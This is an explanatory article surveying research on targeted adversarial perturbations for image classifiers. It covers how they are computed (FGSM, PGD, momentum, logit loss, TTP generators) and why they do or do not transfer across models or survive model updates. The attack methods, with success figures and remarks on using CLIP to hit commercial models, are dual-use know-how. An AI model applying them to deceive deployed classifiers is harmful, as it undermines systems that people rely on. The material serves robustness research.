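# When adversarial perturbations aimed at a target class survive changes to the model

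## What is an adversarial example, and what does it mean for one to outlast a model?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most research uses image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon. Attacks of this general kind are older than deep learning. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a case study of attacks on SpamBayes, an email spam filter.

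An attacker normally needs a model to compute such a pattern. Owners retrain their models, add new classes and replace them with newer versions, but the altered picture stays the same. An adversarial example outlasts a model if it still has the intended effect after such a change. One idea for making that more likely is to build in features that many different models associate with the intended wrong answer, such as wheel-like shapes for "bicycle". These features are usually called target-class semantics. Testing the idea takes care because "the intended effect" can mean several things.

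### The perturbation and the attacker's goal

Write x for the clean picture, as a long list of numbers with one entry for each pixel and colour channel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier f turns x into a label f(x), and y is the correct label. The attacker adds a second list of the same length, the perturbation δ, and submits x + δ. A perturbation budget ε caps the change to every single entry:

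|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, which researchers usually shorten to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Image files normally store each entry as a whole number from 0 to 255, so budgets are given in 255ths. With ε = 8/255, a stored value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Published experiments use budgets from 1/255 to 48/255, nearly a fifth of the full range. A high success rate with a large budget is a weaker result than the same rate with a small one.

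The attacker may have either of two goals:

- untargeted: f(x + δ) ≠ y
- targeted: f(x + δ) = t, for a chosen wrong label t

The label t is the target class. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but the reverse does not hold. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any of the 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs t.

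### One gradient step, and many

A classifier learns by reducing a loss J(x, y), a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's internal weights, and then adjusts the weights. An attacker can run nearly the same calculation with the weights held fixed, and find out how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. The result is the gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, keeps only its sign:

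δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Each pixel value moves up by ε where that raises the loss and down by ε where that raises it. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target class and goes the other way, so as to make that class more likely:

δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes can be enough. The model's score is a weighted sum w·x, so adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. Choosing δ = ε · sign(w) makes every term of w·δ positive, and with n weights of average size m, the score rises by εmn. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072. If m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score rises by about 0.96, although no pixel value moves by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same strength makes some terms positive and others negative, so if the weights are all of similar size, it typically shifts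 the score by less than 0.02.

Experiments with real networks are consistent with this explanation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Perturbations computed to fool the classifier reduced its accuracy to zero at roughly a sixteenth of the noise's strength.

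Deep networks are not linear, however, so the gradient at x is a reliable guide only close to x. Iterated methods therefore take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the step

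xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the limit. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel value that starts unchanged and moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit after four steps and stays there.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier steps. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows the sign of the total:

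gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓJ(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)

The division puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. μ sets how much earlier gradients count. At μ = 0 the method is plain iterated FGSM, and at μ = 1 all earlier gradients count in full. Each of the T steps has size ε/T, so the total change cannot exceed the budget. A targeted attack again uses the loss for t and subtracts the step.

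The three methods differ most when the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and tries it on another. Dong and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a classifier called Inception v3, with a budget of 16/255. Single-step FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of the pictures and a related model, Inception v4, on 28.2%. Ten plain steps fooled Inception v3 on 100% but Inception v4 on only 22.8%. With momentum, the figures were 100% and 48.8%. Taking more plain steps on one model can therefore make a perturbation less likely to survive a switch to another.

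### Surrogates, victims and transfer

An attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and gives the perturbed input to a victim model. The two can be the same if the attacker has the victim's weights. When they differ, success on the victim is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues first reported transfer in December 2013, in the paper where they coined the term "adversarial example". Some of the dig images they altered to fool one network also fooled networks with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on an entirely separate set of digits.

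Targeted transfer is much harder than untargeted transfer. Dong and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations on three models at once, with a budget of 16/255. These fooled Inception v3, which was not among the three, on 87.9% of pictures. For targeted attacks they used six surrogates and tripled the budget to 48/255, but Inception v3 assigned the target class to only 17.6% of pictures. The set-ups differ, but the larger budget and extra surrogates should, if anything, have helped the targeted attack.

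All of these methods compute a new δ for each picture, whereas a universal perturbation is a single δ meant to work on any input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 10/255 and tested them on 50,000 others. Depending on the network, one perturbation changed the label of 78% to 94% of the new pictures. These attacks were untargeted. A universal perturbation can also have a target class, so that the same δ has to make the network label pictures of dogs, lorries and teapots as, for example, "skyscraper".

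Recent targeted attacks often use CLIP, a public model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers that represents a point in a shared space. Training on 400 million captioned pictures moved matching pictures and captions closer together in that space and mismatched ones further apart. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with the names of the candidate classes and picks the closest. It matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled pictures on which ResNet-50 had trained. CLIP is useful to attackers because it can place any named class in its space, even if they have never had access to the victim model. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate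 to Fool Them All*, used CLIP as their only surrogate for universal targeted perturbations.

### How a model changes

The change that sounds mildest is retraining the same model. A network's weights start as random numbers, so repeating the training with the same design and data but new random numbers produces different weights. The new network may make nearly the same decisions on ordinary pictures, but the attacker relied on the old network's gradients.

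Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. How much the model changes depends on how long the training runs and how different the new data are. The list of labels may stay the same.

In class-incremental learning, the owner trains one classifier in stages, and each stage adds new classes to the list. As *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Learning* (2023) explains, the model typically gets a new output unit for each new class, and at test time it isn't given the stage a picture belongs to. It therefore has to choose among all the classes it has learned so far.

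The main difficulty here is catastrophic forgetting, which *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* (2019) defines as an abrupt and nearly complete loss of earlier knowledge after only a few rounds of training on something new. In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, introducing ten classes at a time. When they simply continued training on each new group, accuracy averaged 26% over the ten stages. With MEMO, a method that extends the network as classes arrive, the average was 72%. Other remedies mix stored examples of old classes into the new training data, or penalise the new model for departing from the old model's outputs.

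Finally, the owner may replace the model with a new version. A company that sells access to a model can change its design, training data and size all at once, and outsiders may learn little more than the new name. For the attacker, this is ordinary transfer to a different model, which may share only its task with the old one.

In all four cases, the internal representations of pictures and the boundaries between classes both move, which is called drift. A perturbation that carried a picture just across the old boundary into the target class may now fall short of the new boundary or point in the wrong direction.

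### Three outcomes after an update

Suppose an attacker computes a targeted perturbation δ on the old model and doesn't change it after the model is updated. Given x + δ, the updated model may still output the target class t. It may output some other wrong class, in which case the perturbation still causes an error, but not the one the attacker chose. Or it may output the correct class y, in which case the perturbation is what Liu and colleagues call benign noise.

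A success rate combines these three outcomes into one number, and how it combines them matters. In an invented example, none of 100 test pictures belongs to the target class, and every model labels all of them correctly when they are clean.

| Model | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct answer | Targeted success rate | Untargeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 6 | 4 | 90% | 96% |
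| After update A | 30 | 45 | 25 | 30% | 75% |
| After update B | 5 | 70 | 25 | 5% | 75% |
| After update C | 5 | 15 | 80 | 5% | 20% |

The targeted rate counts only pictures given the target label, while the untargeted rate counts pictures given any wrong label. After update A, one researcher could report that the attack has lost two thirds of its strength and another that it mostly survives, based on the same 100 answers. Updates A and B have the same untargeted rate, but the attacker gets the intended label six times as often after A. Updates B and C have the same targeted rate, but most pictures are still mislabelled after B, while most are labelled correctly after C. A defender would care about that difference, but the targeted rate alone doesn't show whether a perturbation still causes other errors or has become no more harmful than noise.

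In real experiments, models also mislabel some clean pictures, so a classifier that is right only 26% of the time would give an untargeted "success rate" of 74% with no perturbation. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only pictures that all their models had labelled correctly when clean. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted changed labels, so a picture that went from a wrong label to the right one would also add to their figure. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that counts only the examples that had already fooled the surrogate. If the 30 target-class answers after update A all came from the 90 original successes, that formula would give 33% rather than 30%.

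When a model goes through many updates, researchers may also average over them. Liu and colleagues do so with a measure that amounts to a sustained success rate. For M stages of class-incremental learning and C test pictures, it is

(1 / (M · C)) × the number of pairs (i, j) for which fᵢ(xⱼ + δ) = t

where fᵢ is the model after stage i and xⱼ is the j-th picture. The average includes f₁, the model on which the attacker computed δ in the first place. An attack that worked perfectly on that model and never again would therefore still score 10% over ten stages.

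## Does a perturbation contain features of its target class?

When researchers call a perturbation "semantic", they may mean any of three things. Suppose a photograph of a dog is altered so that a classifier labels it "bicycle". The perturbation may contain visible features, such as wheels or spokes that people may recognise when it is amplified. It may instead contain shared features, which look like static to a person but which independently trained classifiers all use as evidence for "bicycle". Or it may only move the photograph close to bicycle pictures in one model's embedding space, where each picture is represented by the list of numbers that the model computes before it chooses a label.

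When an attacker makes a model predict the target class, the input's internal representation almost automatically moves close to that class, because the model computes its class scores from that representation. Only features shared between models give a direct reason to expect the perturbation to work on a model the attacker has never seen. Target-class features that people can see in the perturbation would help if other models rely on them too, but that needs testing.

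### Training a new model on perturbed pictures

One test for shared features is whether a new model can learn from them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran this test. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it is. With two classes labelled −1 and +1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

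E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is also robust if the correlation remains after the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps a classifier on clean pictures, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change.

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and had four steps:

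1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training picture, pick a target class t and use PGD to find a perturbation that makes the classifier answer t.
3. Save the perturbed picture with t as its label.
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures alone, then test it on clean pictures with their correct labels.

Here the budget limited the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.5. A perturbation of that length spread evenly over 3,072 entries changes each by about 2.3/255. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

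With targets chosen at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of clean test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original training set. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, with perturbations limited to a length of 3, accuracy was 87.9%. Since the random labels were unrelated to the original contents of the pictures, the classifier must have learned from the perturbations.

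The perturbations might also have slightly strengthened visible features of the target class. To address this objection, Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version that assigned labels by a fixed rule, so every cat, for example, got the label "deer". A classifier that learned from the visible contents would then call clean cats "deer" and be wrong every time. The new classifier was right on 43.7% of clean pictures and gave the shifted label on only 16.2%.

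Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures. The original classifier's perturbations transferred most often to the designs that learned most from these pictures, and the pattern held for targeted attacks. Five designs is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that perturbations transfer when two models rely on the same non-robust features. All of this is evidence for shared features, but it doesn't show that people could see them.

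A linear classifier helps explain how a pattern that looks like noise can teach a model anything. Suppose there are two classes and training starts from zero weights. Each step adds some of the pictures from class +1 and subtracts some from class −1, so the trained weights are

w = Σ aᵢ · yᵢ · xᵢ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

For this model, the gradient of the score with respect to the picture is w. A perturbation that follows the gradient towards class +1 is therefore a blend of training pictures from that class minus a blend of those from the other class.

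Suppose we add such perturbations, each of length ε, to n pictures with random target labels and train a second linear classifier on the result. In its first step, the pictures' contents enter with random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √n times the length of one picture. The perturbations all push the weights in the same direction, so they add up to nε. For n = 50,000, ε = 0.5 and pictures of length 30, the pictures contribute about 6,700 and the perturbations 25,000. The second classifier's weights therefore end up pointing mostly in the same direction as the first's, although nearly half of its training labels were wrong. Deep networks are more complicated, but perturbations could add up in them in a similar way.

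### Perturbations that work on only one model

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built targeted perturbations without these shared features. The method uses the attacked classifier f and ten other classifiers f₁ to f₁₀, which have the same design but different random starting weights. It looks for a perturbation that minimises

J(f, x + δ, t) + the average over i of J(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

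The first term makes f answer with the target class. The second makes the other ten keep giving the correct answer.

With a budget of 8/255 per pixel value, ordinary PGD perturbations succeeded on f for 99.6% of pictures and transferred the target label to a newly trained classifier for 52.1%. Nakkiran's perturbations succeeded on f for 98.6% and transferred for 0.8%. The new classifier was not one of the ten, so the low transfer was not limited to the networks the perturbations were made to avoid. With a length budget of 2.5, the transfer rate was 82.5% for PGD and 1.7% for Nakkiran's perturbations.

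Nakkiran also repeated the fixed-rule training experiment in four runs. The table compares them with the original run by Ilyas and colleagues, which used a length budget of 0.5.

| Perturbations in the training set | New classifier gives the correct label | New classifier gives the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, length 0.5 (original experiment) | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| PGD, length 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
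| PGD, 8/255 per pixel value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, length 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Non-transferring, 8/255 per pixel value | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new classifier learned almost nothing about clean pictures from the non-transferring perturbations, and instead learned to associate the visible contents with the wrong labels. The effect varies a lot even with ordinary PGD. At 8/255, the new classifier's predictions followed the visible contents more often than the perturbations.

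The second term in Nakkiran's method rewards the correct answer on ten models, so it may add shared features of the correct class as well as remove those of the target. That could have made the wrong labels easier to learn. Still, a perturbation can clearly make one model predict the target class without containing anything that other models use to recognize that class.

Both kinds of perturbation can exist because a network's gradient reflects patterns learned from the data, which other networks are likely to learn too, and accidents of its own training. Ordinary PGD follows both. Nakkiran's second term penalises the shared patterns but not the accidents.

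A toy example shows how such accidents can arise. Nakkiran generated nearly all-black and all-white pictures with a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple rule based on overall brightness would withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But when a network was trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 made it misclassify nearly all test pictures. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

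In their reply, published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that both kinds exist. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features are partly responsible for adversarial examples, so fixing accidents of training would not remove the problem. They also pointed out that their account of transfer predicts perturbations that don't transfer and don't help a model trained on them recognize the target class.

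### Universal perturbations look like the target but transfer poorly

Unlike the perturbations discussed so far, a universal perturbation cannot depend on the details of any one picture. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) tested how this affects a network's response. They gave VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, a picture alone, a perturbation alone and the two added together. Then they measured how closely the 1,000 class scores for the sum correlated with the scores for each part.

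They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of those cases.

When a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" was added to a picture, the model's scores for the combination followed its scores for the perturbation alone, and their correlation with its scores for the picture alone was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the perturbation acts as the dominant feature and the picture acts as noise. By contrast, perturbations computed for a single picture worked only in combination with that picture, and the scores they produced on their own resembled a response to noise.

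If pictures act only as noise added to a universal perturbation, it shouldn't matter much which pictures are used to compute it. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations from photographs of places instead of ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 10/255. GoogLeNet then gave the target label to an average of 60.0% of ImageNet test pictures across eight target classes, about as many as when the perturbations were computed from ImageNet pictures.

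This dominance did not carry over to other families of network. A "sea lion" perturbation computed on ResNet-152 made that network classify 70.2% of images as sea lions, but the rate was only 0.07% on GoogLeNet and 1.6% on VGG-16, the highest for any transfer between families. Between the closely related VGG-19 and VGG-16, the rate was 44.5%. The dominance result is therefore evidence that the perturbation is close to its target in one model. Zhang and colleagues also saw sea lion-like patterns in the perturbations, but dominance and visible features together did not produce transfer between families.

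In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared universal and ordinary targeted perturbations on a ten-class version of ImageNet. The universal ones contained recognisable dog and cat heads, birds and outlines of cars. To check whether the classifier responded to these parts, they cut out 64 random patches and tested each on its own. The patches that most often produced the target label were also the easiest to recognise. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways or up, while ordinary ones did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

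When Park and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment, ordinary perturbations gave a new classifier 74.5% accuracy on clean pictures. Universal perturbations gave at best 23.2%, even though they have recognisable animals in them. Guessing would give 10%. Accuracy was 34.3% when they computed each perturbation to work on 16 pictures at once, and 19.1% when they used 256. Universal perturbations also transferred less often than ordinary ones for all ten target classes, both to a retrained copy of the same design and to VGG-16.

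A likely reason is that many shared features are weak patterns that an attacker can use only by adapting them to a particular picture. A perturbation that has to work on every picture keeps a few strong patterns that suit the surrogate and loses the rest. A recognisable bird in a perturbation is therefore poor evidence that the perturbation will survive a change of model.

### Slightly robust surrogates

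An attacker can also get more shared features by choosing a different surrogate. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* used surrogates trained on perturbed pictures with their correct labels. This adversarial training discourages a model from relying on patterns that a small change can reverse. Its strength is the maximum length of the perturbations. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon found a large difference even at a strength of 0.1, which is less than a tenth of 1/255 per entry if spread evenly over an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

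They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, gave each a random target class and computed perturbations on ResNet-50 surrogates with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the share of pictures that each victim classified as the target class. Xception, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, like the surrogates, while ViT and the version of CLIP tested are transformers.

| Victim | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained at strength 0.1 | Surrogate trained at strength 1 |
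|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Making the surrogate too robust can weaken transfer. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate does not use many of the brittle features that ordinary victims still use, so perturbations computed on it do not change those features. The best strength was about 0.1 for convolutional victims and higher for transformers.

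A second experiment tested whether matching a target in one model gives a picture features that other models also detect. The researchers perturbed each picture so that its embedding in the surrogate matched that of a chosen target picture, regardless of the resulting label. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two pictures' embeddings in other networks, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. With an ordinary surrogate, the average similarity was 0.33 in VGG-16 and 0.07 in ViT. With the slightly robust surrogate trained at strength 0.1, it rose to 0.53 and 0.20, still well below 1. So a picture can be close to its target in an ordinary surrogate but far from it in other models. The same problem arises when attackers use closeness in CLIP to predict success on commercial models.

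An earlier paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), suggests why robustness to small changes would make features more widely shared. Many brittle features may be small parts of larger patterns that people can recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Two ordinary networks may use different parts of the same dog, while robust networks have to use more of the whole dog.

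To test this, they trained classifiers on perturbed and relabelled pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that the classifiers learned mainly brittle features. They then tested the classifiers on pictures rebuilt to keep only the features that a robust network uses. If brittle and robust features were unrelated, the classifiers should have scored no better than chance. With random targets on CIFAR-10, they scored 21% to 23%, against 10% for chance. With targets set by a fixed rule, which guards against leaks of visible features, they scored only 11% to 14%. On nine ImageNet classes, the fixed rule gave 22% to 24%, against 11% for chance. The two kinds of feature therefore overlap, though on CIFAR-10 the overlap is small under the fixed rule. The fixed-rule classifier also got only 21.9% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures right, half the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported.

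### What people see in a brief glance

In the tests described so far, researchers looked for visible features in amplified perturbations. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) instead measured the effect of perturbations on 38 viewers. The researchers computed each perturbation on ten classifiers at once, some with an added layer that blurred the edges of the picture roughly as the eye does. Each viewer saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by patterns that cut short further processing, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

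In the most informative condition, which used a perturbation budget of 40/255, neither answer was correct. For example, a viewer might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation only degraded the image, viewers would choose each answer half the time. For all three pairs of classes (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage), they chose the target class significantly more often than chance.

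In another condition, participants could choose the correct answer, and the budget was 32/255. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength and texture but broke its alignment with the picture. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate with the perturbation than on clean pictures, and 22 were less accurate with it than with the upside-down version. Of the 32 who judged broccoli and cabbage, the counts were 21 and 23. The upside-down perturbations changed the answers of two test classifiers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

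These perturbations contained visible features of the target class in a limited sense. They swayed quick judgements, but people with enough time generally still recognised the original object. The budgets were four to five times the 8/255 common in other experiments. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that using ten classifiers was important, and in one cat picture the resemblance to a dog became weaker as they removed classifiers. Perturbations built to exploit features shared by many models may therefore also look more like the target class to people, but one picture is not enough to establish this. Universal perturbations show that a perturbation can look like its target class to people without exploiting features shared by many models.

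### Superposition: reaching the target through unrelated features

The accounts so far all assume that a perturbation that raises the score for "bicycle" contains features of bicycles. A more recent explanation, based on superposition, drops this assumption. In superposition, a network represents more features than its embedding space has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in that space, but the directions can't all be at right angles, so some overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates those that overlap with it.

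Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how an attacker could use this. If a perturbation activates features unrelated to the target by amounts aᵢ, and their directions overlap with the target's direction by oᵢ, it adds Σ aᵢ · oᵢ to the target's activation. Fifty such features, each activated by 0.2 with an overlap of 0.1, would add 1.0. On ordinary pictures few features are active at once, so the overlaps add little.

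In small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally went with greater vulnerability, and that adversarial training reduced both. For ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, they used a sparse autoencoder to estimate how many features were active. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 features on average, and images perturbed with PGD activated 351. This increase would be expected if attacks work through many small overlaps. But Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a full-size network, so they couldn't determine how much of its vulnerability to attacks comes from superposition.

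For transfer, two networks would also need similar overlaps. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using small networks that represented seven classes in two dimensions. They varied how strongly the inputs for different classes tended to occur together in the training data. With independent inputs, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred together in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of co-occurrence linked all seven classes, the networks arranged the classes almost identically, and 98% transferred. In networks with one dimension per class, which need no superposition, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

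On this account, models may share the overlaps between features as well as the patterns that mark the target class. Gorton and Lewis argue that the relabelling experiment also fits it, because the perturbations would still contain combinations of features that are useful for real pictures, but they did not test this argument directly.

In full-size image classifiers the evidence is more mixed. When Stevinson and colleagues made a vision transformer classify a truck as a car, the perturbation also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps in the model's final layer. Across many attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on classes that were neither the original nor the target was 0.89 when they forced the ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The researchers conclude that superposition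 is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary, so vulnerability could also come from the brittle data patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found and the accidents of training that Nakkiran isolated.

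## How do attacks build the target class into a perturbation?

A targeted attack needs some description of its target class. The simplest is a single output of the surrogate, such as its score for "bicycle". An attacker can also use photographs of bicycles, or the word "bicycle". The choice affects transfer because the more an attack relies on one surrogate's class boundary, the more it depends on details peculiar to that surrogate's training.

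### Raising the target's score

Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. If zₜ is the target's logit, the target's probability is

pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

with the sum running over all classes. Early targeted attacks usually minimised cross-entropy, −log pₜ, which is also the usual loss for training classifiers. Its gradient with respect to zₜ is pₜ − 1. That is close to −1 at the start, but only −0.01 once the surrogate gives the target a probability of 99%, and −0.0001 at 99.99%. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, minimised −zₜ instead. The gradient of this logit loss is always −1, so the attack can keep raising the target's score after the surrogate is already certain.

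Shrinking gradients can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM and PGD keep only the gradient's sign. The two losses also push in different directions. Let φ be the picture's embedding just before the logits, and wᵢ the weights that turn it into the logit for class i. Rearranging a formula from *S⁴ST* (2024) gives the cross-entropy gradient with respect to φ as

−(1 − pₜ) · (wₜ − w̄)

where w̄ is the average of the other classes' weights, with more weight on classes that the surrogate currently finds likely. An attack that follows wₜ − w̄ moves away from those rival classes, straight across the surrogate's boundary with them. The logit loss follows wₜ alone, so it depends less on which classes this one surrogate confuses with the target.

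*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) measured the gap between the target's logit and those of the other classes for 50 adversarial examples computed on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy loss, the gap soon stopped growing. A wider gap should help the perturbation transfer, because another model's decision boundary may lie further away.

Zhao and colleagues compared the losses on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives targeted success with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

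| Victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |

Earlier studies typically stopped after 20 steps or fewer, when the two losses still give similar results. These attacks also resized and padded the picture at random before computing each gradient. Without these random changes, targeted transfer stayed poor, and momentum alone made little difference. Transfer also depended on the surrogate. With Inception v3, targeted transfer using the logit loss reached no more than 5.3% on any of the other three networks.

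When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on perturbation size, the perturbations came to resemble the target class. They concluded that targeted transfer relies on features that different models learn and people can also recognise. They then computed universal perturbations from a plain grey picture, without using any photographs. On average across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, perturbations computed with the logit loss made VGG-16 output the target class for 65.9% of pictures, compared with 20.1% for cross-entropy. VGG-16 was also the surrogate, so these rates don't measure transfer.

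### Matching photographs of the target

In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) trained a generator, a network that takes any picture and produces a perturbation for it in a single pass. Each target class needs its own generator. The method, called TTP, uses about 1,300 pictures of the target class, while the logit loss needs none.

During training, the surrogate's weights stay fixed. The surrogate processes a perturbed picture and a real photograph of the target, and a softmax turns its outputs for each into a list of proportions, P and Q. The generator learns to minimise

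KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P), where KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pⱼ · log(Pⱼ / Qⱼ)

This sum is zero only when the two lists match. Suppose the surrogate gives a real photograph of a fire engine a probability of 80% for "fire engine", 12% for "tow truck" and small probabilities for other vehicles. Cross-entropy would reward the generator for pushing "fire engine" to 100%, whereas TTP rewards it for reproducing all of these probabilities, including the 12% for "tow truck".

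An additional loss term applies the same matching to rotated, cropped and recoloured copies of the pictures, which favours patterns that survive such changes. Another compares how similar the pictures within a batch are to one another, so that the perturbed pictures cluster in roughly the same way as real photographs of the target.

Naseer and colleagues argue that TTP doesn't need the surrogate's class boundary. That is only partly true of their main experiments, where TTP matched the surrogate's 1,000 class scores. Better evidence comes from a version that used MoCo, a network trained without labels, which has no class boundaries. Its perturbations still transferred, and did better than those from two earlier kinds of generator that relied on a classification layer.

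The researchers tested TTP on ten target classes, using 49,950 ImageNet pictures for each and a perturbation budget of 16/255. TTP generators trained on ResNet-50 achieved 81.6% targeted success on DenseNet-121 and 78.2% on VGG-19, compared with 71.7% and 58.5% for GAP, an earlier generator method that used cross-entropy. When the generators were trained on VGG-19, a weaker surrogate, TTP's advantage on DenseNet-121 was much larger, at 45.8% to 16.2%. The kind of picture perturbed during training mattered little. Generators trained on ResNet-50 to perturb paintings instead of photographs reached 84.8% on DenseNet-121.

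Describing the target class in more detail has a drawback when the perturbation budget is small. Zhao and colleagues compared TTP with the logit loss, using DenseNet-121 as the victim model.

| Surrogate and budget | TTP | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 16/255 | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-50, 8/255 | 37.5% | 44.5% |
| Four ResNets, 16/255 | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| Four ResNets, 8/255 | 63.2% | 92.6% |

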